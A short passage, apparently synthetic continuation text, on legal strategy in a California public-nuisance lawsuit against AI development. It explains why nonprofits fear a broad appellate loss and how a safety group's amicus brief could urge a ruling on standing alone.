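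The worst outcome for the nonprofits would be to lose on appeal on a broad ground. If a published California decision held that developing AI can never be a public nuisance, every trial court in the state would have to follow it, even in later cases with better evidence. LASST wrote its *McKinniss* brief to limit this kind of damage from someone else's lawsuit. If the November case goes badly, another safety organisation could file a similar brief, asking the judges to rule against the plaintiffs on standing alone, without deciding the nuisance question.
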